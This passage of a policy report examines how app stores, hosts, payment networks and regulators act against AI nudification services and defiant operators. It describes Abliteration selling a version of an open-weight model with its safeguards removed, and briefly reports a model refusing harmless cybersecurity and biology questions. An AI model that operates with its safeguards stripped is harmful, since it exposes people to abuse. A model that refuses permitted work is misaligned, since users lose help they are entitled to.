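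Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google’s profits* (2026) explains that Chiu focused on payments to get around Section 230. According to the letters, Apple and Google had been on notice about such payments for nearly a year, InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026) reports. That notice may have been what a large group of state attorneys general wrote to search and payment companies about deepfake pornography in August 2025 (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta to Companies*, 2025).

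This evidence of knowledge could matter a lot, because AB 621's presumption may not apply. The stores could argue that a face-swapping app's primary purpose is making jokes.

Google removed all five of its apps. Apple removed three, began closing their developers' accounts, and told four other developers to fix violations or face removal. Apple's statement does not account for its eighth app. Eight of the 13 apps were gone within days, whereas after 18 months Chiu had still not served every defendant in his suit against the websites.

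The 28 days ended on 13 August, and by early December San Francisco had apparently not sued either company. Chiu's 9 September complaint to Meta, *Advertisements Containing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026), refers to his office's work on nudification apps as "investigations". In October Apple changed its guidelines to ban nudification apps explicitly, including those disguised as ordinary photo editors. Two weeks later WIRED reported on a network of more than 400 apps that could make sexual deepfakes. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) recounts both events and calls the new guideline close to "empty talk", since Apple's rules already prohibited such apps. Sherman is a campaigner who wants attorneys general to act against the stores, but the 400 apps support her view that the letters did not solve the wider problem.

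### How many apps the stores miss

The Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, has searched Apple's and Google's app stores twice. For *Broken Promises*, published in January 2026, the group searched for terms such as "nudify" and "undress" and tested dozens of the resulting apps, along with others from a list supplied by the broadcaster CNBC. Its researchers uploaded AI-generated pictures of clothed women and asked for nude versions, or tried to swap a woman's face onto a naked body. They found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could show a woman nude or in minimal clothing. Because 38 apps were in both stores, the total was 64 different apps, with a combined 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue.

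The second search, published in April as Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design*, tested how easily an ordinary user would come across such apps. The researchers used new accounts, entered seven search terms, and tested the top ten results for each. The searches returned 46 apps at Apple, 18 of which could undress women, and 49 at Google, 20 of which could. According to the group, the apps it identified had a total of 483 million downloads and $122 million in revenue. Some news reports combine these figures with the January count of about 100 apps. Both stores also sold adverts for such apps. When a researcher typed "AI NS" into Apple's search box, it suggested "image to video ai nsfw", and searching for that returned several more such apps.

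These totals show how widely available the apps are, but not how often people abuse them. Many downloads must have been harmless, since the apps also make dance videos and cartoon portraits. The revenue figures are more useful for judging the stores' incentives. At a 30% commission, Apple and Google would have earned at most about $37 million of the $122 million. Penalties of $25,000 per violation would cancel that after roughly 1,460 violations, which a court could easily find if it counted each purchase separately.

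Apple and Google removed many apps each time someone gave them a list:

| Who complained in 2026 | Found at Apple | Apple removed | Found at Google | Google removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Transparency Project and CNBC, January | 47 | 27 | 55 | 31 |
| Tech Transparency Project and Bloomberg, April | At least 18 | 15 | At least 20 | 7 |
| San Francisco, July | 8 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

The table covers only removals soon after each complaint, and Google was still reviewing apps when the April report appeared. But less than three months after the January removals, about 40% of the apps in the top search results could again digitally undress women. The stores respond quickly to outside complaints but seem much worse at finding the apps on their own.

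The threat of removal also led some developers to change apps that stayed in the stores. In January, DreamFace had produced a video of a woman dancing topless, but by the second investigation it would only show her in a bikini. RemakeFace and Collart had also stopped producing nudes in the same tests. The Polish developer of AI Dress Up, an app with more than 10 million downloads, added stronger filters to its Android version the day it replied to the researchers. The stores' leverage works best on developers like these, which were neither defiant nor well hidden and had a lawful business to protect.

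Daffalla and her colleagues, from Cornell and Georgetown, studied apps that do not advertise nudity. They searched both stores for "face swap" and collected 420 apps, 210 from each. They excluded 265, mostly because the app had no suitable face-swapping feature, did not work, or had since disappeared from the store. The 43 that disappeared were about a tenth of the original list, so listings turn over quickly even without a lawsuit. The remaining 155 apps let users choose both the face and the body.

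The researchers tested each app by hand with four pairs of AI-generated pictures, covering men and women with light and dark skin. Each pair consisted of a clothed person's face and a nude body. If an app gave an unexplained error, they tried again with clothed pictures to find out whether it was refusing nudity or was simply broken. The results were poor:

| Result | Apple | Google | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
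| Made all four nude swaps | 68 | 41 | 109 |
| Refused some | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Refused all four | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Apps tested | 85 | 70 | 155 |

The headline figure of 70% covers only the 155 apps tested, not all 420. Half of the apps that refused some swaps failed only on pictures of people with dark skin, so their filters protected those people less. The failure rate was 80% at Apple and 59% at Google, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Daffalla and colleagues suggest that Google's policy may explain the difference, because Google requires apps with generative AI to block prohibited content and Apple had no equivalent rule. Apple's October guideline may not close this gap, because it bans hidden nudification features, and a face-swapping app that simply lacks a filter has no hidden feature.

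No developer described any of the 155 apps as a nudification app. The researchers found no reliable sign of which apps were unsafe in their popularity, store descriptions, terms of service or privacy policies, so a store has to test each app. It is reasonable to expect this of Apple and Google, since three academics tested all 155. Only three of the 70 Android apps came from developers in the United States, so American prosecutors would find it very hard to sue most of the developers directly.

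### An operator that denied the law applied

On 28 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the Chinese AI company DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected and where the company stored it. By the next day the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, and on 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. The GDPR covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, and having an app in the Italian App Store is good evidence that a company does so.

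The app disappeared from the app stores before the Garante issued its order, so an official inquiry was apparently enough. But existing copies still worked, and the website did not depend on either store. South Korea had a similar experience in February, when DeepSeek suspended new downloads after the privacy regulator raised concerns. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the regulator could only advise them to be careful about what they typed. DeepSeek was more cooperative there, and the app returned in late April after the company revised its privacy policy.

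In Germany the regulator had to ask the app stores to act against DeepSeek. In May 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, told DeepSeek to stop unlawfully sending German users' data to China or withdraw its app. DeepSeek did neither. On 27 June Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. The act lets anyone notify a hosting company of illegal material, and the company can become liable if it then does nothing. Google said it was reviewing the notice. Neither company announced a removal, and the app apparently remained available in Germany in the following weeks.

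Kamp's notice had limited legal force. Under the Act, a notice establishes that a company knows about illegal content only if a careful company could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. Apple and Google would have had to judge whether Chinese law protects Germans' data well enough, which is much harder than recognising a fake nude. A binding order against the stores would have removed that difficulty, but Kamp did not issue one.

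DeepSeek also publishes open-weight models, which other companies can offer in their own apps and which no app store can recall. A privacy rule can still work in this situation. If a German company runs the model on its own servers in Frankfurt, its customers' questions don't go to China, which is what Kamp wanted. But a rule against what a model can generate would fail, because other companies could still offer the same model.

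### Gab and Parler

Gab, which much later defied Ofcom, was an early test of how exclusion from app stores affects an operator that refuses to change. Apple rejected its app in 2016, and Google removed it in August 2017 for violating its hate speech policy. Gab carried on through its website and offered Android users a file they could install themselves. It survived and years later had the money to build a chatbot. Exclusion may well have limited its growth, but nobody can know how large it would have become with an app in both stores.

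Parler, another social network popular with the American right, lost far more in a few days. Google suspended Parler's app on 8 January 2021, two days after the attack on the US Capitol. Apple followed on 9 January, when Parler was the most popular free app in its store. Amazon stopped hosting Parler soon afterwards, which took the service offline.

*Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi, West and colleagues, 2023) tracked the browsing of more than 100,000 Americans to see where Parler's users went. Parler's audience collapsed, but its users did not reduce their total activity on fringe networks. Gab and the video site Rumble grew, so Gab gained from the removals even though it was in neither app store. Parler lost its host as well as its apps, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the app stores' removals.

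Apple let Parler back in May 2021 after it agreed to stricter moderation. This changed little beyond the iPhone app, which no longer showed posts that Parler labelled as hateful. People could still read those posts on Parler's website. Google did not restore the app until September 2022.

Users may find it even easier to replace a removed AI tool. A Parler user who moved to Gab had to hope that friends would move too, whereas someone who wants a fake nude needs only another app that works. But a teenager acting on impulse may be less persistent than a committed political activist. None of the app studies measured whether removals reduced the number of fake images.

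### Ways around a removal

The simplest alternative is a website, which an iPhone user can open in a browser and save to the home screen like an app. The nudification websites that Chiu sued in 2024 attracted a large audience without needing either store. Android users can also install apps directly from a website, as Gab's users did. Google announced in August 2025 that it would require developers of such apps to verify their identity, starting in four countries in September 2026. This would make it harder for developers to hide who they are, though they could still give a false name or someone else's. In the EU, iPhone owners can also use alternative app stores, which set their own content rules.

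A developer can also return under a new name, which is why Chiu asked for repeated checks. But a name change is not always evasion. Tech Transparency Project found an iPhone app called Uncensored AI — No Filter Chat, unrelated to the Omaha service, that would show a woman topless. Its developer in Tokyo said he had not known it could do this, tightened the settings and renamed it Chat AI - Simple AI. Closing a developer's account is a better defence than removing one app, but an operator who hides their identity can open another through a different company.

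404 Media's *Apple’s Huge “Dual Use” Face Swap App Problem Is Not Going Away* describes face-swapping apps that look harmless in Apple's store but whose developers promote them on other platforms for making sexual deepfakes. Chiu told Meta in September that 182 adverts containing apparent AI-generated child abuse material had led to apps that researchers had confirmed could nudify people or put them into sex videos. An app reviewer who looks only at the store page would miss such advertising, but Meta publishes a searchable library of its adverts, so Apple and Google could check what developers promise there.

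Removing an app also leaves the general-purpose model behind it unchanged. In April, Grok's own app refused to undress women in the Tech Transparency Project's tests, but the Tokyo developer's app was using Grok to generate its images. A store can remove that app, but another developer can connect a new one to the same model the next day, and only xAI can fix the model for every app that uses it.

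### When the app belongs to a large company

Apple and Google treated X and Grok much more leniently than the small apps. In January 2026 people were using Grok to undress women and children in photographs posted on X. According to *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), Canada's privacy commissioner later cited estimates of about 1.8 million sexualised images since 29 December and more than 6,000 an hour by 8 January. Three Democratic senators and a coalition of women's and advocacy groups asked the stores to remove both apps, but the stores kept them.

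There was a case for waiting. X has many millions of users who had nothing to do with the images, and removing it would have cut off new users from a large amount of lawful speech. X also limited the feature to paying subscribers and later promised to block edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Fear of removal may have contributed to these changes, but regulators in Britain, the EU and California were investigating at the same time, and Indonesia had blocked Grok. The argument about lawful speech is much weaker for the separate Grok app, because Apple could have left X alone and suspended only Grok until xAI fixed the problem.

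Apple had been quicker to remove ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of US immigration agents. It did so in October 2025 at the Justice Department's request, and 9to5Mac reports that Apple was widely criticized for citing its rule on "objectionable" content. No court had found ICEBlock illegal. A store that can remove a nudification app without a hearing can do the same to a lawful app the government dislikes, and a small developer has little power to resist.

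Stores will remove even a very popular app if keeping it could bring large enough legal penalties. In January 2025 Apple and Google removed TikTok, which had about 170 million American users, because a federal statute required its Chinese owner to sell it and exposed the stores to penalties of up to $5,000 per user, or $850 billion in theory. They restored it in February, after the Trump administration assured them they would not be penalised. The stores faced no comparable threat when the senators wrote about Grok, since even AB 621's presumption leaves out general-purpose chatbots.

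## Web hosts, cloud providers, model repositories and payment networks

An AI service on the open web can manage without an app store, but it still needs several other companies. When somebody uses a nudification website, roughly this happens:

1. The browser looks up the site's domain name, which the operator rents through a registrar.
2. The request passes through a company that speeds up delivery and filters out attacks. Without this protection, anyone could knock the site offline by flooding it with traffic (a distributed denial-of-service, or DDoS, attack).
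3. A web host sends back the page.
4. The visitor signs in, often with a Google account, and uploads a photograph.
5. The visitor pays by card or in cryptocurrency.
6. A computer with a powerful graphics chip runs the image model. The operator probably downloaded the model from a public repository, a website where developers share such files.

If one of these suppliers withdraws, the operator loses about

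R × T + S

where R is the service's daily revenue, T is the number of days it takes to find a replacement, and S is the cost of switching. In the deterrence condition for fines, this loss belongs in L if disobeying the rule is what makes the supplier leave.

T varies greatly between suppliers. A nudification app that earns $100,000 a year loses about $274 for each day offline, so losing a web host that it can replace within a day does it little harm. The table ranks the seven things a service needs by how much trouble their loss is likely to cause. The order is a rough judgement, and there is better evidence for payments and hosting than for computing.

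| Rank | What the service needs | Who can supply it | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Card payments | Two main card networks, and the few banks that accept risky sellers | Days to weeks |
| 2 | Computing for a large model | A few big cloud providers and some smaller firms that rent out AI chips | Days to weeks |
| 3 | Attack protection | A few large companies and some small ones | Days |
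| 4 | Domain name | Hundreds of registrars, but only one registry for each ending | Minutes, though customers must then find the new address |
| 5 | Web hosting | Thousands of companies | About a day |
| 6 | Sign-in | A few large companies, or the operator's own password system | Hours |
| 7 | Model files | A few large repositories, or anyone with a copy | No time at all if the operator saved the files |

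Sign-in ranks low even though Google dominates it, because an operator can ask visitors for an email address and a password instead. Computing ranks high only for large models. A small image model runs on a single graphics card, which the operator can buy or rent almost anywhere.

### Who supplies the nudification sites

Lakatos's 2025 investigation for the publication Indicator, *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, reports that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or delivery for 62 of 85 nudifier sites, and that 53 let visitors sign in through Google. Coinbase, PayPal, Mercuryo or Telegram helped some sites take card payments, either directly or through an intermediary called Luxury Fintech. The publicity seems to have changed little. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* found that ten leading sites received more than 10 million visits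 in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. Five of the ten still used Cloudflare and six still offered Google sign-in.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem*, a larger survey published in March 2026, covers 181 sites with more than 40 million unique visitors a month. Cloudflare protected 104 of them, and another 28 used the hosting company Vercel. Namecheap had registered 65 of the domains. These shares can't be compared with those from 2025 to show a trend, because the newer survey also counted face-swapping and photo-editing sites that lacked safeguards. It found no sign that the suppliers knew what these customers were doing.

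Payments were harder to trace. The researchers found references to Square on 39 sites, Stripe on 25 and PayPal on 20, but a logo does not prove that the company processes the site's payments. When they examined 28 of the busier sites closely, they found card payments that passed through cryptocurrency firms. The customer sees an ordinary Visa checkout, the site receives cryptocurrency, and the customer's bank may have no way to tell what the purchase was for. One site recruited "dealers" to accept money through their personal Venmo or Cash App accounts, and advertised earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month.

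Many operators also keep spare sites. Among the 28, the researchers identified at least 12 groups of domains that appeared to share an operator, partly by matching the small icons shown in browser tabs. If a registrar cancels one address, the operator may therefore lose only part of its traffic. It would still lose some, since just over half the visits to the ten largest sites came from people going directly to the address.

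### Kiwi Farms

None of these surveys measured what happens when suppliers leave. The best evidence on that comes from Kiwi Farms, the forum whose owner later sued Ofcom alongside 4chan. Its members are known for harassing people and publishing their personal details. In August 2022 one of them made a false murder report that sent police to the home of a Canadian trans activist. She started a campaign on Twitter to make Cloudflare drop the forum, and several companies withdrew over the next two months:

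| Date in 2022 | Who withdrew | What happened to the forum |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Cloudflare, its attack protection company | Activity fell by about 20%, and visitors moved to a Russian address |
| 5 September | DDoS-Guard, the Russian replacement | The Russian address went down, and visitors tried others |
| 15 September | DiamWall, the next replacement | Within days every address was down, for about a week |
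| 23 October | Zayo, one of the largest internet carriers | The forum went silent for another week |

Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023), in *No Easy Way Out*, measured the effect of Cloudflare's withdrawal by comparing the weeks before it with the rest of 2022. They used the forum's 10.1 million public posts since 2013, its Telegram messages, estimates of web traffic and the posts on a rival board. The forum's posts, active users and traffic all fell by about half. Activity on the rival board did not change significantly, so a general decline in such forums probably doesn't explain the fall, and few users seem to have moved there.

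Most of the people who left were casual users. Before the disruption, about 9% of users wrote 80% of the posts. Roughly half of this core stayed, compared with 13% of casual users. The publicity also attracted 1,488 newcomers, whose posts were more toxic than other members' for the first few weeks. The forum's owner built his own attack protection and moved the site to a hosting company he had founded.

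The campaigners failed to close the forum, but halving its audience may have spared some people harassment. The researchers could not tell whether it did, because they had no data on harassment outside the forum.

An AI site would probably lose casual users too, and most customers of a nudification service are likely to be casual. But those users could go to another of the 181 sites, so halving one site's traffic could leave the total number of images almost unchanged.

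### Parler without its host

Parler had about 2.3 million daily users when Amazon stopped hosting it on 11 January 2021. It returned with another host on 25 February. Its users were already moving to other fringe networks during this period, but many other Americans were also visiting those networks after the attack on the Capitol. To separate the two, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used data from people whom the research company Nielsen pays to let it track their browsing. They compared 344 people who had used Parler in December 2020 with 652 similar people who had used other fringe networks instead. The effect of the shutdown is the change among Parler users minus the change in the comparison group:

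| Chance of visiting on a given day | Desktop | Mobile |
|---|---|---|
| Parler | Down 7.4 percentage points | Down 17.6 points |
| Other fringe networks | Up 10.9 points | Up 15.9 points |
| All fringe networks, including Parler | No significant change | No significant change |

Adding the first two rows would double-count anyone who visited both kinds of site on the same day. The study covers only a few weeks of unusual political unrest, and it counts visits rather than what people read or wrote.

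*Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023) found that measured toxicity fell significantly after Parler came back with stricter rules. The rules could have caused the drop, but so could the departure of Parler's angriest users to Gab and Rumble.

Amazon's withdrawal left Parler's competitors running, which made it easy for users to move. The same would happen if a host dropped one nudification site. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest acting against several fringe networks at once, though neither their study nor the 2026 nudification survey tested this. Going by the supplier figures, this is at least possible for nudification sites. If Cloudflare dropped all 104 of its customers in the survey on the same day, users would have far fewer places to go until the operators found other protection.

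### Spam sellers and their banks

Researchers have studied payment refusal most closely among companies that used spam to sell counterfeit medicines and software. Every card purchase involves the seller's bank, called the acquiring bank, which is responsible to Visa or Mastercard for what the seller does. In 2011 a team of computer scientists bought goods advertised in spam to identify the acquiring banks. Three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in their study. Sellers could get a new domain for less than a dollar, but getting a new merchant account took at least five days.

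A bank also commonly withholds 10% of a risky seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover possible refunds, and the seller can lose all of it. Suppose the app with $100,000 a year takes only cards and needs 30 days to find a new bank. It would lose $8,200 in sales and up to $4,900 in withheld money. The maximum total of $13,100 is about 48 times what it would lose from a day without a web host.

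Trademark owners began to exploit this weakness in a systematic way:

1. An investigator makes a test purchase, and the card records reveal the seller's bank.
2. The trademark owner complains to the card network.
3. The network warns the bank and threatens it with a fine. Krebs on Security (2012) explains that the networks' contracts prohibit sales of goods that are illegal in the buyer's country, and that the fines increase if the bank does nothing.
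4. The bank disputes the complaint or closes the account.

To find out whether this worked, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, followed 40 sales programmes for about two years and completed 429 purchases. They noted each time a merchant account went out of use and checked where the same seller's next payment went. Trademark owners had complained about 48 of these accounts but not about the other 185:

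| What happened next | No complaint | Complaint |
|---|---|---|
| The seller used the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| The seller used a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| The researchers could not buy anything again | 18% | 21% |

Complaints clearly drove sellers from one bank to another, which was expensive for them. The complaints had much less effect on whether a seller could take cards at all. The difference between 18% and 21% could easily be due to chance, and some sellers had learned to recognise and refuse test buyers.

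Counterfeit software was an exception. One manufacturer complained about every seller and then about each new account the sellers opened. The researchers could make no further purchase in 38% of the cases with a complaint, compared with 18% of those without. The 38% figure covers only 16 accounts, but it is supported by messages from several sellers announcing that they were closing. A seller of medicines wrote on a Russian-language forum that Visa was "burning us with napalm".

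The surviving sellers adapted. Some demanded identity documents from new customers to keep investigators out, and one marketer said this left him with about 10% of his orders. Others disguised medicines as groceries or cosmetics in the payment records. Two programmes that sold software dropped the complaining manufacturer's products, so that it no longer had standing to complain, and kept selling other manufacturers' products.

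Pressure from the card networks became routine but did not end the trade in counterfeits. Trademark owners now report sellers through a shared scheme, which has led to the closure of more than 5,000 merchant accounts since 2012, according to IACC's *RogueBlock*. But WUSF (2016) carried a report that counterfeiters often reappeared soon after a closure with the same web address and bank. The summary of a talk published by USENIX (2016) also describes "bullet-proof" card processors designed to withstand complaints.

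Much of this should apply to nudification services, which also sell to ordinary people who are used to paying by card. An investigator could identify the bank by buying one image made from an AI-generated face. The main difference is that several of the nudification sites in the 2026 survey seemed to prefer cryptocurrency, whereas spam sellers who tried Bitcoin in 2012 had little success with it. These sites still display card logos, which suggests that many customers would not bother to buy cryptocurrency first. FuehrerLLM's makers planned to rely on cryptocurrency from the start, but they recruit committed believers, who are probably more willing to go to that trouble.

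### Civitai

Civitai is a website where people share AI image models and pay to generate pictures. Many of the models were small add-ons that teach a general image model to reproduce one person's face, and users made nonconsensual pornography with them. Civitai is an American company with well-known investors, so it was not openly defying rules or hiding. It changed its rules several times in 2025 under pressure from its payment companies.

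404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* describes how Civitai first banned depictions of incest and several fetishes and made models of real people harder to find. This did not satisfy its card processor. Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) told users that card payments were about to stop, and an update added that the processor had left a day early. On 22 May, Civitai announced that it would remove all models and images of real people, including harmless ones. Its *Policy Update* (2025) called this "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners."

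In October Civitai (2025) announced the relaunch of a second site, which accepts card payments but has no sexual content. Its original site still allows sexual images, but users must pay for them with a separate currency.

404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users organised on the chat service Discord to save the models, and uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, a much larger repository. Tensor.Art, a competitor that could have hosted such models, restricted pornographic and celebrity models in July because of similar pressure. Payment companies can therefore push several repositories to adopt similar restrictions, which a host cannot do by dropping one site, but they have much less influence over people who share files for free.

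### Which withdrawals the law caused

It would be a mistake to credit all of this to legal rules. No statute or court order required any of the suppliers to leave:

| Withdrawal | Immediate reason | Part played by law |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare and others from Kiwi Farms | A public campaign and threats of violence | None |
| Amazon from Parler | Amazon's terms of service | None |
| Banks from spam sellers | Card network contracts | Indirect, because the contracts prohibit illegal sales |
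| Card processor from Civitai | The processor's own policy | Probably small |

Law had somewhat more influence on Civitai's next step, a ban on content depicting real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* says the company attributed the ban partly to new rules in the United States and Europe. Three days before the announcement, President Trump had signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate deepfakes without consent. But Civitai told its users that the payment companies had set the deadline.

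The spam cases are the clearest example of a law being enforced through private contracts. Without trademark law, the manufacturers would have had no illegal sale to complain about. The card networks provided the investigation process and the fines, so no judge had to find the seller. Any country that bans nudification services gives the networks a similar reason to act, even if the operator never appears in court.

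California's AB 621 goes further by making some suppliers legally responsible themselves. It had been in force for about two months when the Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted 104 sites using Cloudflare. The count is little evidence of whether the law works, since the law's presumption applies only after a supplier has received evidence about a particular customer, but it may help victims and prosecutors decide where to send notices.

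A legal duty would also last longer than a campaign. Tweets against Kiwi Farms fell almost to zero within weeks of Cloudflare's withdrawal, while the forum's owner kept working. But Vu and colleagues doubt that courts could act as quickly as the companies did in 2022. They argue that if a regulator had to go back to a judge each time the forum found a new supplier, each round would take months instead of hours.

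### The case against infrastructure companies judging content

Cloudflare itself made a version of the civil-liberties argument on 31 August 2022, when it said that it should not decide which lawful websites deserve protection and would rather act on a court order than on popular opinion. Three days later it dropped Kiwi Farms, citing an "immediate threat to human life" and a slow police response, but it still said that a legal process would have been better.

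Part of the worry is that infrastructure companies have only crude tools. A social network can delete a single post, but a company that filters attacks can only protect the whole site or stop protecting it. Once it stops, whether the site stays online depends largely on criminals, since anyone can hire a DDoS attack for as little as $10. Cloudflare's decision to drop Kiwi Farms also accidentally cut off a New Zealand neo-Nazi group because it used the same hosting company, and a charity could be cut off the same way.

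A provider's decision to drop a customer is more serious when the customer has few alternatives. Harica, a Greek organisation that issues security certificates used by some dark web sites, announced in May 2023 that it would revoke those of Kiwi Farms. It postponed the decision after someone pointed out that only one other organisation in the world issues such certificates.

Payment companies have similar power over far more people, and they often use it against lawful businesses. 404 Media's *Stripe forbids sex work but profits from non consensual porn* cites a survey by the Free Speech Coalition, a trade group for the adult industry, in which nearly a quarter of the industry's workers and businesses said Stripe had banned them. The American Civil Liberties Union has asked the FTC to investigate Mastercard's treatment of sex workers. Critics make the same complaint about pressure on the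 games site Itch.io in 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games*. Civitai's ban also covered respectful portraits of politicians, because payment companies could accept a blanket rule more easily than a judgement about each picture.

Suppliers can reasonably reply that they may choose their customers. Vu and colleagues agree that dropping Kiwi Farms was a contractual matter and did not violate free speech. A company that refuses to judge its customers still takes money from people who harass others, or protects them for free. The civil-liberties argument is also weaker for services built to make fake nude images of people without their consent, because a payment company can recognise these services without taking a view on anyone's politics.

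### Identifying cloud customers

Governments have also tried to regulate the supply of computing directly, by making cloud providers find out who their customers are. Banks have long had such duties. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a version for American cloud companies with foreign customers:

1. The provider would collect the customer's name, address, contact details, source of payment and internet addresses.
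2. It would verify the identity of foreign customers and of the people who own them.
3. Foreign companies that resell American cloud services would have to do the same.
4. The provider would tell the department if a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.
5. The department could restrict or forbid accounts for particular customers or countries.

The department had not finished the rule when President Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked the Biden order that was the basis for the AI reporting duty. The identity checks were based on Trump's own order of January 2021, which remained in force. No final rule seems to have followed, so in late 2026 American cloud providers apparently still have no general federal duty to verify their customers, though they must obey sanctions and export controls. California legislators passed a narrower requirement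 in 2024 for companies that sell enough computing power to train the largest models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

Rules like these would affect large models far more than small ones. The Biden order provisionally set the reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations. A common 2024 AI chip performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so reaching the threshold in three months would take roughly 32,000 chips, and very few companies could supply that many without noticing. Teaching an image model one woman's face takes a handful of photographs and perhaps an hour on a gaming computer, which performs less than a hundred-millionth of the threshold's operations in that time.

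Running a finished model requires much less computing than training it, but size still matters because the model has to fit in memory:

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

An identity check at a cloud provider can catch an operator who rents chips to run a large model, but not one who runs a small model on a laptop. A model with 1 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. Holding it requires at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and most operators would rent them. A model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, needs about 4 gigabytes and fits on a good laptop.

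Even for large models, identifying customers does not stop anyone by itself. It would help mostly against concealed operators, who would have to use a false identity, a careless reseller or a provider in another country. A defiant operator such as Gab would willingly give its name. As an American company, Gab would also fall outside the federal proposal, which concerned foreign customers. A provider would need a separate legal duty, or a reason of its own, to refuse such an operator service.

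### Models that need no supplier

Someone who runs a downloaded open-weight model at home does not depend on a company that can cancel their contract. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, notes that people can run the smaller models on their own machines, while the larger ones usually need a cloud setup. Suppliers therefore keep some influence over the use of large open-weight models, but they lose it as hardware improves and small models become more capable.

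Removing a model from a repository only affects people who haven't downloaded it yet. Civitai's users had weeks of warning and saved thousands of models. Removal may still discourage someone who would have to search for a working copy and learn to install it, but people who already have a copy can make images for others. On 4chan, users post photographs of women they know and ask for fake nudes. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that those who make the images, admiringly called "wizards", often work for praise instead of money. Payment networks can't stop people who work for praise, though 4chan could delete the requests.

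Legislators could act earlier by restricting the release of open weights. Masnick thinks this would be a serious mistake for the United States, because developers around the world would build on Chinese models instead. Open weights also let a hospital or a small company use AI without sending its data to a competitor or depending on one provider. Many of the best open-weight models already come from China, so an American rule on release would not apply to their developers.

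Abliteration, a company that opened in Palo Alto, California, in 2025, combines several of these problems. It sells access to AI that it says "doesn't say no". Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, reports that its newest model, launched at the end of August 2026, is a version of GLM-5.3 with many of the usual safeguards removed. The Chinese company Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model just weeks earlier. Abliteration advertises its version for offensive cybersecurity work that other models refuse. A spokesperson said its models still won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm.

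Abliteration operates openly and isn't defying any federal rule, since none requires AI developers to include particular safeguards. The Trump administration's voluntary checks on new models exempt open-source ones. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it alarming that American companies can sell "dangerous capabilities without any regulation". The product also has a legitimate market. Security researchers have to attack systems to test them, and many customers had complained that Anthropic's Fable 5 refused harmless questions about cybersecurity and biology.

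If legislators decided to ban such services, Abliteration would be among the easiest companies to stop. It has an American address and paying customers, and it probably rents the computing needed to run a model as large as GLM-5.3. Its suppliers could drop it today, but they have no legal reason to. Closing the company would end a convenient service for people who can't modify or run the model themselves. But it would not affect Z.ai's original files, so anyone with the skill and enough computing could remove the safeguards again.

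## Blocking orders, domain seizures and prosecution

Some operators will always find a supplier willing to serve them. Governments have stronger powers to use against them. A court can order broadband companies to block a site, police can take over its domain name, and prosecutors can try to put the operator in prison.

### How a British blocking order works

Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023* provides for two main kinds of business disruption measure. A service restriction order, under section 144, binds companies that supply a site with services such as payments, advertising or search listings, whether or not those companies are in the UK. An access restriction order binds the companies that connect people to the site, such as broadband providers and app stores. Under section 146, Ofcom can ask for this stronger order only if a service restriction order has failed to prevent significant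 harm or would probably be too weak.

Either order takes four steps:

1. Ofcom concludes that the operator is breaking its duties and that the breach is continuing.
2. It applies to a court, naming the companies that the order should bind and what each of them should do. It can apply without warning the operator if it explains why.
3. A judge decides whether the grounds exist and whether the order is proportionate.
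4. The companies block the site or withdraw their services. One that refused would be disobeying a court.

The operator can ignore all of this and still lose its British audience, though not for an unpaid fine alone.

The Act also provides for interim orders, which a minister, Kanishka Narayan, described as "fast tracked" in a written answer in April 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Internet*, 2026). Ofcom is less optimistic about their speed. Griffiths told the Lords committee that an interim order takes about as much evidence as a full one.

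No court seems to have granted any of these orders by early December 2026. Ofcom had threatened 4chan with one. In January, Ofcom said it could seek a block on X over Grok's image editing but would first have to clear a high bar (Figueiredo, *Grok ban remains on table, but UK regulator warns of ‘high bar’*, 2026). The law firm Linklaters thought the powers had "moved closer to deployment" in May, when Ofcom announced that it was preparing an application against a suicide forum (Linklaters, *The UK's Online Safety Act heats up*, 2026).

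### The forum that Ofcom nearly blocked

This forum had started blocking British visitors in 2025. The Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity, links the forum to more than 130 deaths in the UK. Ofcom (2026) found that the block did not work properly, because registered British users could still log in without a virtual private network (VPN). It fined the American provider £950,000 and warned that it would apply to a court if nothing changed.

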